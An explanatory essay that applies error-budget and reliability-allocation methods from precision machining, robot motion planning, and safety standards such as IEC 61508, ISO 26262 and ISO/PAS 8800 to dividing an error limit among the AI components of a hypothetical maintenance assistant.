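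*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether risk rises during a run. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The difficult tasks fail early, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy, and the risk appears to fall over time even though it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate changes in risk during a run from differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhao applied this method to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One release of the data suggested rising risk for five frontier models, but in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results also assume that a long task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one, which the data can't test.

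Agents differ in how often they recover from mistakes at least as much as in how often they make them. After a first mistake, the software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied solved the task 72% of the time, and the computer-use agents only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because failing tests and error messages expose programming mistakes. An allocation for a looping component should therefore limit errors per request, and the component's team should report both how often a run goes wrong and how often it recovers. If the hypothetical planner made a mistake on 10% of requests and recovered from 70% of those mistakes, it would contribute errors to 3% of requests, compared with 8.1% if it recovered from only 19%.

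## How do robot and machine builders divide a permitted error?

Machine builders have the same problem, but they can measure in millimetres how far each slide, bearing and motor puts the tool off target. R. R. Donaldson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote a report on error budgets in 1980. Callaghan, of Independent Quality Labs, credits him with first describing the method behind two American engineering standards from the 1990s. According to Knowt's *Error Budgets*, a set of study notes, Donaldson assumed that errors in the same direction add up and that every error has a physical cause that engineers can isolate, measure and control.

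### From the parts to the tool tip

In Frey's description, the designer lists the sources of error, works out the effect of each at the tool, and combines them. The total must fit within the tolerance, the largest error the job allows. *Precision Machine Design Error Budget* (Slocum, 2012) sorts the sources into four types: geometric errors (such as uneven rails), bending under load, expansion from heat, and errors from the process itself.

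The same error does more harm in some places than in others, mainly because a small tilt grows with distance. Machine Design's *Mathematical Model Works In Six Dimensions for Accurate Large Machine Positioning* gives a formula for this, which in one direction simplifies to

$$\text{error at the tip} = \text{sideways error} + \text{tilt} \times \text{distance to the tip}.$$

Each source of error has a sensitivity coefficient, the number that multiplies its error. A design exercise from MIT uses a robot arm with a reach of 1.5 metres and a permitted error of 0.1 mm at the end. A tilt of 0.004 degrees in the base joint would use up the entire permitted error. The same tilt in a joint 15 cm from the end would use a tenth of it, so the base joint needs much better bearings than the wrist. For machines with many moving parts, designers describe each part's position relative to the next with a matrix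 and multiply the matrices together. University of Utah's *Fundamentals of Errors* compares this to linking "beads on a string".

Designers rarely get the division right the first time. Slocum (2017) recommends a second round of budgeting that adds loads and stiffness to the model, so that the designer can resize bearings and structural parts before drawing the machine in detail.

### Two ways to combine errors

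Suppose three sources cause errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 mm at the tip. Worst-case addition gives 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.9 mm. The usual alternative is the root-sum-square, which squares the errors, adds the squares and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 1.2^2} = \sqrt{1.69} = 1.3 \text{ mm}.$$

The smaller figure takes into account that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the international reference for measurement laboratories, uses the same formula for independent errors and adds terms for correlated ones.

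The 1.3 mm is valid only if the errors are independent, centred on zero, and small enough that doubling an error doubles its effect. All three figures must also be standard deviations, which measure typical spread, or the same fixed multiple of them.

The result is then a standard deviation too, so it isn't a limit. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the total exceeds 1.3 mm about a third of the time. If 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 mm are hard limits instead, and every value within them is equally likely, the total still exceeds 1.3 mm about 6% of the time, though it can never exceed 1.9 mm.

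Squaring also makes the largest error dominate. Removing the 0.3 mm error would reduce the total only from 1.3 to 1.26 mm, whereas halving the 1.2 mm error would reduce it to 0.78 mm. This is one reason to rank the sources of error by size before dividing the tolerance among them. Seoul National University's *Error Budget* treats this ranking as the main purpose of an error budget. Slocum expects the four types of error to be about equal in a well-designed precision machine. Four equal errors could each take up a quarter of the tolerance under worst-case addition, or half of it under root-sum-square.

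### A pick-and-place robot

In a second invented example, a robot uses a camera to find a part, picks it up and places it in a slot. The part is allowed to land up to 2 mm to either side. All the errors below are standard deviations.

| Source | Error | Sensitivity | Error at the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 pixels | 0.5 mm per pixel | 0.4 mm |
| Calibration between camera and arm | 0.5 milliradians | 0.8 mm per milliradian | 0.4 mm |
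| Arm's base joint | 0.2 milliradians | 1 mm per milliradian | 0.2 mm |
| Part slipping in the gripper | 0.8 mm | 1 | 0.8 mm |

The root-sum-square of the four errors is exactly 1 mm, so the slot's edge is two standard deviations away, and the robot misses on about 4.6% of placements if the errors are normally distributed. If all four errors rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be their sum, 1.8 mm, and the robot would miss about 27% of the time. Money is best spent on the gripper, because halving the slip would cut the misses to about 0.6%, while a perfect camera would only cut them to 2.9%.

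The calibration error must be treated separately because it doesn't vary from one placement to the next. It averages zero across many robots, but each robot keeps the same offset until someone recalibrates it. About one robot in 20 would have an offset of 0.8 mm or more and would miss at least 9.6% of the time. A factory that owns one of these robots would therefore see more than twice the miss rate that the fleet average of 4.6% predicts.

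### Moving risk to where it helps

A robot that travels can hit something at any point on its route, so its operator will usually want to limit the chance of a collision over the whole trip. Planning software divides this limit among time steps. If $\delta_t$ is the permitted chance of a collision at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is the limit for the trip, the union bound guarantees the limit as long as

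$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_T \le \Delta.$$

Each $\delta_t$ sets a safety margin between the planned path and the nearest obstacle. For a limit of 5% over 20 steps, an equal split gives 0.25% per step. With normally distributed position errors and an obstacle on one side, that requires a margin of 2.81 standard deviations at every step. If one step instead gets 4% and the other 19 share the remaining 1%, the margin at that step shrinks to 1.75 standard deviations, while the others grow only to 3.28.

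Dividing the permitted risk unevenly along a path helps when the path is tight in only a few places. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, compare it to driving a racing car. A good driver risks going close to the wall at corners, where it shortens the route, but not on straights, where it gains nothing.

Their method, iterative risk allocation, finds the corners automatically. In the version that Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, give for systems with normally distributed disturbances, it works as follows:

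1. Divide $\Delta$ equally among all the constraints, meaning every obstacle boundary at every time step.
2. Find the cheapest path that respects the resulting margins.
3. Wherever the path doesn't touch the margin, calculate the actual risk $r$ there, which is lower than the allocation $\delta$. Replace $\delta$ with $\alpha\delta + (1-\alpha)r$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so that part of the unused risk comes back.
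4. Share the recovered risk equally among the places where the path does touch the margin.
5. Plan again, and stop when the cost no longer improves or when the path touches every margin or none.

No round can make the path worse, because taking back unused risk leaves the current path valid and loosening the margins elsewhere only adds options. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best split, but in the paper's simulations it usually matched or beat a slower standard method after 300 rounds.

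*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) compares an equal split of the permitted risk with an optimised one. Each method planned a vehicle's path around an obstacle in 100 random positions, with a 1% limit on failure. Under the equal split the vehicle failed only 0.02% of the time, so nearly all the permitted risk went unused. With the optimised split it failed 0.95% of the time and its control cost was about 7% lower. The optimised plan had a lower control cost in all 100 cases, but it took 25 seconds to compute instead of 0.4.

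*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) simulates a spacecraft docking with a 3% risk limit. Splitting the permitted risk equally produced a plan that used 1.23%. Iterative allocation used 2.998% but reduced the cost function by only 7%. Ono and Williams report a much bigger gain for an underwater vehicle, whose average height above the sea floor fell by 44%, but the method they compared against was overcautious in other ways besides its equal split. An operator who would prefer less risk than the limit allows may not want the optimised plan, because it uses nearly all the permitted risk.

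Reallocation matters more when an equal split makes the task impossible. In *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, Parimi and Williams (2025) gave teams of five or ten simulated robots one risk budget to share. Teams with fixed equal shares failed at every budget tested, because some robot always needed more than its share. When the software could move risk between robots, the success rate was high and barely depended on whether the initial split was equal. The tests put equal shares at a disadvantage, because the tightest budget was the smallest total with which the team could finish. "Risk" here is a learned score for passing close to obstacles, so it doesn't translate directly into a chance of collision.

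One of the two reallocation methods multiplies each path's risk by a penalty rate and adds the result to the path's length. Each robot chooses the path with the lowest sum. The rate rises if the robots' combined risk exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. The central software still enforces the total budget, but each robot compares only its own paths.

Equal splits remain common because they are simple. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) calls fixed equal shares "the standard approximation". *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating AI risk, offers an even split of the permitted failure probability over three components and all future time steps, but warns that this split "need not be efficient". With ten time steps, a 2% limit would leave less than 0.07% for each component at each step.

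### How accurate does perception need to be?

Robot builders also work in the other direction, from what the whole system must do to what its AI component must achieve. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) start from a confusion matrix, which shows how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object. Their simulated car approaches a stretch of pavement that may hold a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. It must stop for a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise.

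At every step the classifier produces a label, and the controller treats it as correct and speeds up, slows down or stops the car. The confusion matrix therefore gives the probability of each change in the car's speed and position. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, and standard software can calculate how likely the car is to meet each requirement.

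In one of their matrices, the classifier recognises a pedestrian two-thirds of the time and mistakes the pedestrian for another object 13% of the time. If the car can move only one cell per step, only the last label matters, and it stops correctly with a probability of 67%. If it starts at ten cells per step, it needs nine labels in a row that make it slow down, each with a probability of 80%, and then the correct label at the end. The probability of that is

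$$0.8^9 \times 0.667 \approx 0.09.$$

With the same classifier, the car's chance of stopping drops from 67% to 9%. Builders can also use the calculation to set the classifier's target. To stop for 98% of pedestrians, the slow car needs a classifier that recognises 98% of them, while the fast car needs ten acceptable labels in a row, so each label must be acceptable about 99.8% of the time.

Badithela and colleagues also traded the classifier's precision on pedestrians against its recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for pedestrians, but the lower precision that came with it made the car stop more often when it didn't need to. Maximising either one couldn't satisfy all the requirements, so a perception team with a target for only one of them could meet it and the system could still fail its requirements.

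The weak point is the assumption that each label is drawn independently from the same confusion matrix. The matrix gives only averages, so it doesn't show how one label relates to the next. A classifier that misses a pedestrian in poor light will probably miss her again a moment later, while in the Tempe crash the labels kept changing.

Later work lets the error model vary with the situation. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates the classifier's behaviour separately for each environmental condition and each state of the vehicle before building the Markov chain. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues take a similar approach to numerical errors, such as a misjudged position. Because errors can depend on the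 vehicle's state (cameras may blur at high speed, for example), they divide the possible states into regions and give each region its own error bound and confidence level, while keeping the confidence for the whole trip fixed. In tests on a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the range of positions that the vehicle might reach was much smaller than with bounds that varied only over time. An integrator could likewise give a retriever different limits for routine and unusual questions, instead of one limit that is too strict for some and too loose for others.

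### Applying this to AI components

The earlier calculation for the retriever and planner showed that sensitivities also apply to AI components. An integrator can also take back allocations that AI components don't use. Suppose the integrator of the maintenance assistant trusts the verifier less than the verifier's team does, and wants at most 6% of work orders to be wrong before verification. Equal shares would allow the retriever, planner and tool wrapper 2% each. Their reported error rates are 4%, 3% and 0.1%, so the retriever's and planner's rates would have to fall by a total of three percentage points. If the integrator cut the wrapper's share to 0.2% and gave the rest to the other two, their rates would have to fall by a total of only 1.2 points.

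A robot's planning software can calculate the unused risk from a model of its errors, but the integrator has to estimate it from tests. If the wrapper's 99.9% success rate came from one failure in 1,000 calls, its true error rate could plausibly be 0.5%, and an allocation of 0.2% would be too small.

A smaller allocation also changes the robot's behaviour immediately, by widening the margin and lengthening the path. Some AI components have a similar control. A planner that can hand doubtful requests to a technician could make fewer errors by handing over more of them, which would let the integrator trade errors against the technicians' time. A component without such a control may need months of work to meet a lower limit, so recalculating its share every few minutes would achieve nothing.

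The arithmetic of distances carries over much less well. A work order for the wrong pump has no length or direction, so a second mistake can't offset it as opposite errors in distance can. Root-sum-square is therefore wrong for failure rates. For the assistant's 4%, 3% and 0.1%, it gives 5.0% instead of the roughly 7% calculated earlier for independent failures. It could still work for quantities the assistant estimates, such as the hours a repair will take, if the estimates are right on average and their errors are independent.

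Language-model errors often break those conditions too. Their effects aren't smooth, as the one-word query changes in Nilayam and Nayak's tests showed, so a sensitivity measured with small changes may poorly predict the effect of larger ones. An integrator also can't assume that the errors are centred on zero. A planner that has learned an outdated torque setting for a machine may use it in every work order for that machine, much as a badly calibrated robot misses on the same side every time. Averaging several of the planner's answers wouldn't remove this error.

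## How do safety engineers divide a permitted failure rate?

Reliability engineers divide failure probabilities, so their rules are closer to what the maintenance assistant's integrator needs than a machine builder's rules for dividing millimetres. A component's reliability is the probability that it works for the whole job. If any component's failure stops the system, and the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a 1998 handbook on electronic equipment, notes that infinitely many combinations of component targets can give the required product, so engineers need a rule for choosing one.

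### Five rules applied to a fire alarm

A hypothetical fire alarm has a detector with a reliability of 0.90, a controller with 0.95 and a siren with 0.99. Their combined reliability is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.846, but the customer requires 0.90.

The simplest rule gives each of the *n* components the same target, the *n*th root of the system's target *R*\*:

$$R_i^* = (R^*)^{1/n} = 0.90^{1/3} \approx 0.965.$$

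The detector's failure rate would have to drop from 10% to 3.5%, while the siren could fail more than three times as often as it does now. According to the handbook, the rule's main weakness is that it sets targets without considering how hard they are to reach.

The ARINC rule, named after an American aviation company, divides the permitted failures in proportion to past failure rates. If a component has a constant failure rate λ per job, its reliability is *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, so rates add up where reliabilities multiply. Each component's allocation is

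$$\lambda_i^* = \lambda^* \times \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}.$$

The failure rates of the alarm's components currently add up to 0.167 and the target permits 0.105, so every component's rate, including the siren's, has to fall by 37%.

An earlier edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338-1A*, also includes a rule from a 1950s advisory group called AGREE, which uses complexity and importance instead of past failures. For components that run throughout the job, it amounts to

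$$\lambda_i^* = \lambda^* \times \frac{n_i}{N} \times \frac{1}{w_i},$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of modules in the component, *N* is the number in the whole system, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the component's failure makes the system fail. Suppose the detector has 50 modules, the controller 30 and the siren 20, and a silent siren matters only half the time because a flashing light also warns people. The siren's importance is then 0.5, which doubles its allocation.

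Under the "feasibility of objectives" rule, engineers use their judgement to rate each component from 1 to 10 for intricacy, immaturity of the technology, running time and harshness of the environment, then multiply the four ratings. A component's share of the permitted failure rate is its product divided by the sum of all the products. In the handbook's example, a guidance system with top ratings for intricacy and immaturity gets 32% of the permitted failures, and the structure around it gets 8%. For the alarm, suppose the detector scores 8 for intricacy and 9 for immaturity, the controller 6 and 6, and the siren 3 and 4, and all three have the same ratings for running time and environment. Their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

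The least-effort rule starts with the weakest component. Raising the detector alone would require a reliability of 0.957, which is higher than the controller's 0.95, so the rule raises both to a common level. In general, engineers sort the components from weakest to strongest and calculate, for each *j*,

$$r_j = \left(\frac{R^*}{R_{j+1} \times \dots \times R_n}\right)^{1/j}.$$

They find the largest *j* for which component *j* is below *r<sub>j</sub>*, raise the weakest *j* components to that level, and leave the others unchanged. For the alarm, *j* is 2, so they raise the two weakest components to √(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.953.

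| Rule | Detector | Controller | Siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reliability | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Equal shares | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| ARINC | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| AGREE | 0.949 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Feasibility of objectives | 0.939 | 0.969 | 0.990 |
| Least effort | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.990 |

All five rules meet the target of 0.90, although AGREE does so only because half of the siren's failures do no harm.

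The least-effort method minimizes total effort only if the same improvement takes the same effort in every component, as when halving the failure rate is equally hard for each. If each halving took twice as much effort for the detector as for the controller, the targets requiring the least total effort would be about 0.938 for the detector and 0.969 for the controller, which is almost the ARINC split. When the effort differs between components, the older handbook recommends dynamic programming, a step-by-step search for the combination that takes the least effort, but engineers still have to know how effort rises with reliability in each component.

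The 1998 handbook also has rules for software. If five programs run at the same time and together may fail 0.05 times an hour, each gets 0.01. If they run one after another, each gets the full 0.05, because only one is running at any moment. This second rule could mislead an integrator. The maintenance assistant's components also run one after another, but its budget is per request, and every request passes through all of them, so their shares have to add up to the budget.

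Two other software rules can conflict, because one permits fewer failures in critical programs and the other permits more in complex ones. The assistant's planner is probably both, so the choice of rule could decide whether its limit is strict or lenient.

### Integrity levels and when engineers may lower them

Many safety standards assign each part a level instead of an exact failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to the equipment maker PR electronics, a SIL 1 function that is used only occasionally may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Functions in frequent or constant use are limited by their chance of failure per hour, which for SIL 4 is between one in a billion and one in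 100 million. Judged only by its number, the assistant's 2% budget would belong in SIL 1.

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails because of mistakes that were there from the start. IEC 61508 therefore also grades the methods used to prevent such mistakes, and it calls this grade systematic capability. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* explains that two elements with capability *N* can together count as *N* + 1 if a design fault in one causes a failure only in combination with a fault in the other. The designers must also justify the elements' independence with an analysis of common causes of failure. According to Microchip's *Rationale*, they may combine elements this way only once, so they can't build a SIL 3 function out of four SIL 1 elements.

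If two SIL 2 elements each failed on 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands, and their failures were independent, both would fail together on 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million demands. That range meets or exceeds SIL 4, but the pair gets credit for only one extra level, SIL 3. This caution is reasonable because two designs can contain the same mistake, which makes them fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

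ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D and a category, QM, for parts that need only ordinary quality management. Splitting a requirement between two parts at lower levels is called decomposition. In a table reproduced by the software company No Magic, a level D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. If QM counts as zero and A to D as one to four, each pair adds up to the original four.

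This addition works only for redundant parts. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each part must be able to achieve the safety goal by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Without that independence, both keep the original level.

The assistant's retriever and planner would not qualify, because neither can produce a correct work order without the other. A planner and a verifier might qualify for a narrow requirement such as "no work order exceeds the maximum torque", if the verifier could block every violation whatever the planner did. But if both took the maximum from the same outdated manual, each would have to meet the full requirement. The integrator has to check this in the assembled system, because a supplier may have certified its component before knowing where it would be used.

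Neither scheme was designed for learned components, but the standards are changing. BSI, the British standards body, has published a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508's software part. The draft sorts AI software into three technology classes and refers readers to separate documents on AI. The new hardware part adds requirements on common-cause failures, and IEC gave 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on it.

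### From missed stop signs to camera frames

In 2024, ISO published a specification on AI in road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through its requirements for a system that detects traffic signs. Developers must assign safety requirements to the AI components and justify the claim that these are enough to meet the requirements on the whole AI system. Each component requirement must trace back to a requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. If the AI system can meet a requirement for only some of its possible inputs, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. None of the requirements Hawkins lists is a formula for dividing a failure rate.

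His stop-sign example shows how developers get from the vehicle to the component:

1. A safety analysis sets the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. The number of signs it is likely to meet in that distance turns this limit into a permitted chance of missing any one sign.
3. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system's architect decides how many detections the vehicle needs before it responds.
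4. The vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign.

The resulting requirement is to detect and correctly locate stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Hawkins adds a limit on false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. As an interface condition, the detector's developers can assume a minimum image quality, because software ahead of the detector can reject images that are too dark or noisy. Rejecting an image could put the vehicle into a safe state.

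A detector can reach the 95% figure without meeting the limit that the figure came from. The figure could mean that the detector misses every sign in one frame out of 20, which is probably harmless, or that it misses one sign in 20 completely. If the vehicle were allowed to miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passed 500 signs in that distance, missing one in 20 completely would produce about 25 misses. Developers therefore also need a limit on repeated misses of the same sign. Badithela and colleagues' calculation for pedestrians similarly depended on how errors in successive labels were related.

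### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish the failure rates that life-critical software requires, which lie between one in ten million and one in a billion. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

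According to Butler and Finelli, the problem isn't solved by models that extrapolate from the way failures become rarer during debugging, or by combining several separately written programs. Combining programs relies on them failing independently, and confirming by testing that two programs almost never fail together would take as much testing as confirming the same tiny failure rate for a single program. When engineers divide a system into parts, the hard task becomes showing that the parts fail independently, rather than measuring each part's failure rate.

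Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also distinguish between building software that meets an extreme requirement and demonstrating that it does, and they consider demonstration the more common obstacle. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Demonstrating the upper end of SIL 4 takes about 30,000 failure-free tests for a function that acts only on demand, which may be feasible, but about 34,000 years of failure-free operation for one in continuous use.

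Defenders of numerical allocation can accept all this and still use numerical allocation for less extreme limits. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest", but a 2% limit is also modest. About 150 randomly chosen requests without an error would support it with 95% confidence. But if an integrator divides the 2% and gives one component a tiny share, confirming that share takes far more tests.

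Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives a more practical reason for keeping the numbers. In British safety practice, operators are expected to reduce risk until further reduction would be impracticable or its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. That is hard to judge without an estimate of how much risk the software adds. Ashmore concedes that measuring software reliability won't be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. But he argues that where it is possible, a developer who only follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

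When testing can't establish a component's failure rate, engineers have to use expert judgement, and doubt about that judgement can matter more than the estimated rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies experts who state both a failure probability and their confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a component fails on at most 1 in 10,000 requests. If the expert is wrong, the component could in the worst case fail every time, so the most cautious estimate of its failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong. Tightening the component's allocation to 1 in 100,000 would barely lower the estimate unless the expert also became more certain.

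### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to adding up component failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents can result from interactions between components that all work as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. The sensors in its legs probably produced a brief signal, as they normally would, when the legs unfolded. The landing software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. A failure budget for the sensors and the software would not have included this interaction. Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem, in which designers identify unsafe behaviour of the whole system and work out how to prevent it.

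One step is to define failure by its result. ISO/PAS 8800 covers harmful behaviour caused by insufficient AI outputs, so a missed stop sign counts as a failure even if nothing has broken. The assistant's budget likewise covers all wrong work orders, whatever their cause, so an integrator who grades finished orders will also count errors that come from interactions between components.

Leveson's objection still applies to the component shares, because none of them covers a mismatch between two components that both meet their targets. A reserve could cover some of the failures caused by such mismatches, but the integrator can't calculate its size from the components' own failure rates. Numerical allocation is still useful for deciding where to focus effort, as long as nobody treats the sum of the shares as proof that the system is safe. The U.S. Department of Defense handbook similarly describes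 allocation as approximate. It uses the targets as guidelines for judging whether a design is feasible, and relies on representative tests to determine whether the equipment meets its requirement.

### Choosing a rule for AI components

The maintenance assistant has a 6% limit on wrong work orders before verification. Dividing that limit equally gave the retriever, planner and tool wrapper 2% each. Their reported error rates are 4%, 3% and 0.1%. Based on those rates, the ARINC method would allot them about 3.4%, 2.5% and 0.08%, and the least-effort method 2.95%, 2.95% and 0.1%.

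ARINC depends on past failure rates, which may no longer apply to an AI component after its builder changes the model. But the rule uses only the ratios between the rates, so the shares would still be right if every team tested its component on the same recent requests and all the tests understated the errors by half. The shares would be badly wrong if only the planner's error rate was too low, which is likely because that rate comes from the model's own confidence.

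ARINC also rewards a team for reporting a high error rate. If the planner team reported 6% instead of 3%, its allocation would rise from 2.5% to about 3.6% under ARINC but stay at 2.95% under least effort. Least effort therefore gives teams that report their own error rates less reason to exaggerate them. If the planner team reported 2% to look good, least effort would hold it to 2%.

The assumption about how much effort each improvement takes is harder to defend. Changing a prompt might halve the planner's errors in an afternoon, or months of work might achieve nothing. The integrator still shouldn't spend effort on the wrapper, because even a perfect one would provide only 0.1 of the required 1.1 percentage point reduction. Any division of that reduction between the retriever and the planner is a guess until both teams have tried some improvements and recorded how much effort they took.

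AGREE's measure of complexity has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A module was originally one vacuum tube and about 15 other parts, and counting a neural network's parameters wouldn't show how often it makes mistakes. The feasibility rule suits a new component better because, as ReliaSoft's *Feasibility of Objectives Allocation Model* notes, it doesn't need a detailed failure history. However, the rule multiplies ratings together, which turns small disagreements into large ones. If the engineers rated the alarm detector's immaturity at 6 instead of 9, its share would fall from 60% to 50%. The integrator can use such ratings for a first split, but should replace it once there are measurements from real requests.

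AGREE's importance factor is worth keeping, because the integrator can measure it by giving the planner wrong passages and grading the resulting work orders. In the earlier calculation, the planner was wrong after 60% of the retriever's misses, so a 4% miss rate led to wrong orders on only 2.4% of requests. Adding the planner's 3% and the wrapper's 0.1% gives 5.5%, which is within the 6% limit. Under every split above, at least one team would have had to improve its component even though the system didn't need it. The integrator would have to measure the factor again after any change to the retriever, since the new version's misses could mislead the planner more often.

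## How can different uncertainty reports be put on one scale?

Every rule for dividing a budget needs error rates that mean the same thing for each component. The four teams behind the hypothetical maintenance assistant each reported something different, so the integrator has to convert their numbers to the same unit before adding or comparing them.

### What common reports leave out

| Report | What it measures | What it leaves out |
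|---|---|---|
| Retrieval similarity | How close the vectors of query and passage are | Whether the passage answers the question |
| Retrieval recall | How much of the relevant text the retriever finds in a test | What the planner does with the text |
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write exactly these words | Whether the words are true |
| Self-stated confidence | The number a model gives when asked how sure it is | How often such answers are right |
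| Call success rate | The share of calls that return without an error | Whether the data are right, and how many calls a request needs |
| Verifier score | How acceptable an output looks to the verifier | How often outputs with that score are wrong |

Token probability is easy to mistake for a success probability because both are probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers often average the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities, so that long outputs don't score lower just for being long, and convert the result back to a number between 0 and 1. Custers and Aslansefat (2026) warn in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* that a model can give a fluent but wrong answer a high probability, so they propose converting this number into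 a success probability with a function fitted to runs whose outcomes are known.

Token probability can also be too low. "Replace the seal" and "fit a new seal" are the same instruction, but the model splits probability between the two wordings, so each may get a low probability even when the repair itself has a high one.

Self-stated confidence must also be checked against known outcomes, usually by calculating the expected calibration error. A team groups outputs by their stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a low calibration error doesn't make stated confidence informative. A planner that states 0.97 for every work order and is right 97% of the time has a calibration error of zero. Its confidence is good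 enough for an error budget, which needs only the average, but it can't help the integrator decide which orders a technician should check.

### The common unit

The integrator can ask every team for an upper bound on its component's risk contribution over all requests, under a stated operational profile and with a stated confidence. Risk contributions have the same denominator, so they can be added. An upper bound is safer than an estimate because a component can do well in a small test by luck.

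If $r_i$ is the risk contribution of component $i$ and $u_i$ is its upper bound, then, as long as all the bounds hold,

$$P(\text{error}) \le r_1 + \dots + r_k \le u_1 + \dots + u_k.$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, turns a count of failures into an upper bound. For *x* failures in *n* independent tests, the 95% bound is the failure rate *u* at which *x* or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

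$$P(X \le x \mid n, u) = 0.05.$$

For the retriever's 20 misses in 500 tests, the upper bound *u* is about 5.8%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, shows that the statistics software R can calculate it with `qbeta(0.95, 21, 480)`. He also proves that the method gives a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. In small tests, the bound is much further above the observed rate. In an example from NIST's *Confidence intervals*, four of 20 items (20%) are defective, and the upper bound is 40%.

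Many evaluations calculate error margins with a simple formula based on the normal distribution, which is unreliable when there are few failures. If a component passes every test, the formula gives an error margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson intervals, along with Bayesian Jeffreys intervals, based on a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value.

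The choice between the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds hardly matters for the retriever, since the Wilson bound is 5.7%. It matters more for rare failures, where a 95% Wilson bound can hold only about 93% of the time. Scholz prefers Clopper-Pearson for rare events such as accidents because it errs on the cautious side, and the same argument applies to an error budget.

### Converting the four reports

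Suppose the integrator of the maintenance assistant draws 500 requests at random from last month's use and has technicians grade the results. The retriever again misses the right passage on 20 of them. Counting every miss as an error is cautious and gives a bound of 5.8% on the retriever's risk contribution. At the earlier rate of 60%, only 12 of the 20 misses would lead to a wrong order, and the bound would fall to 3.9%. To establish this, the technicians would have to follow each miss through to the finished order.

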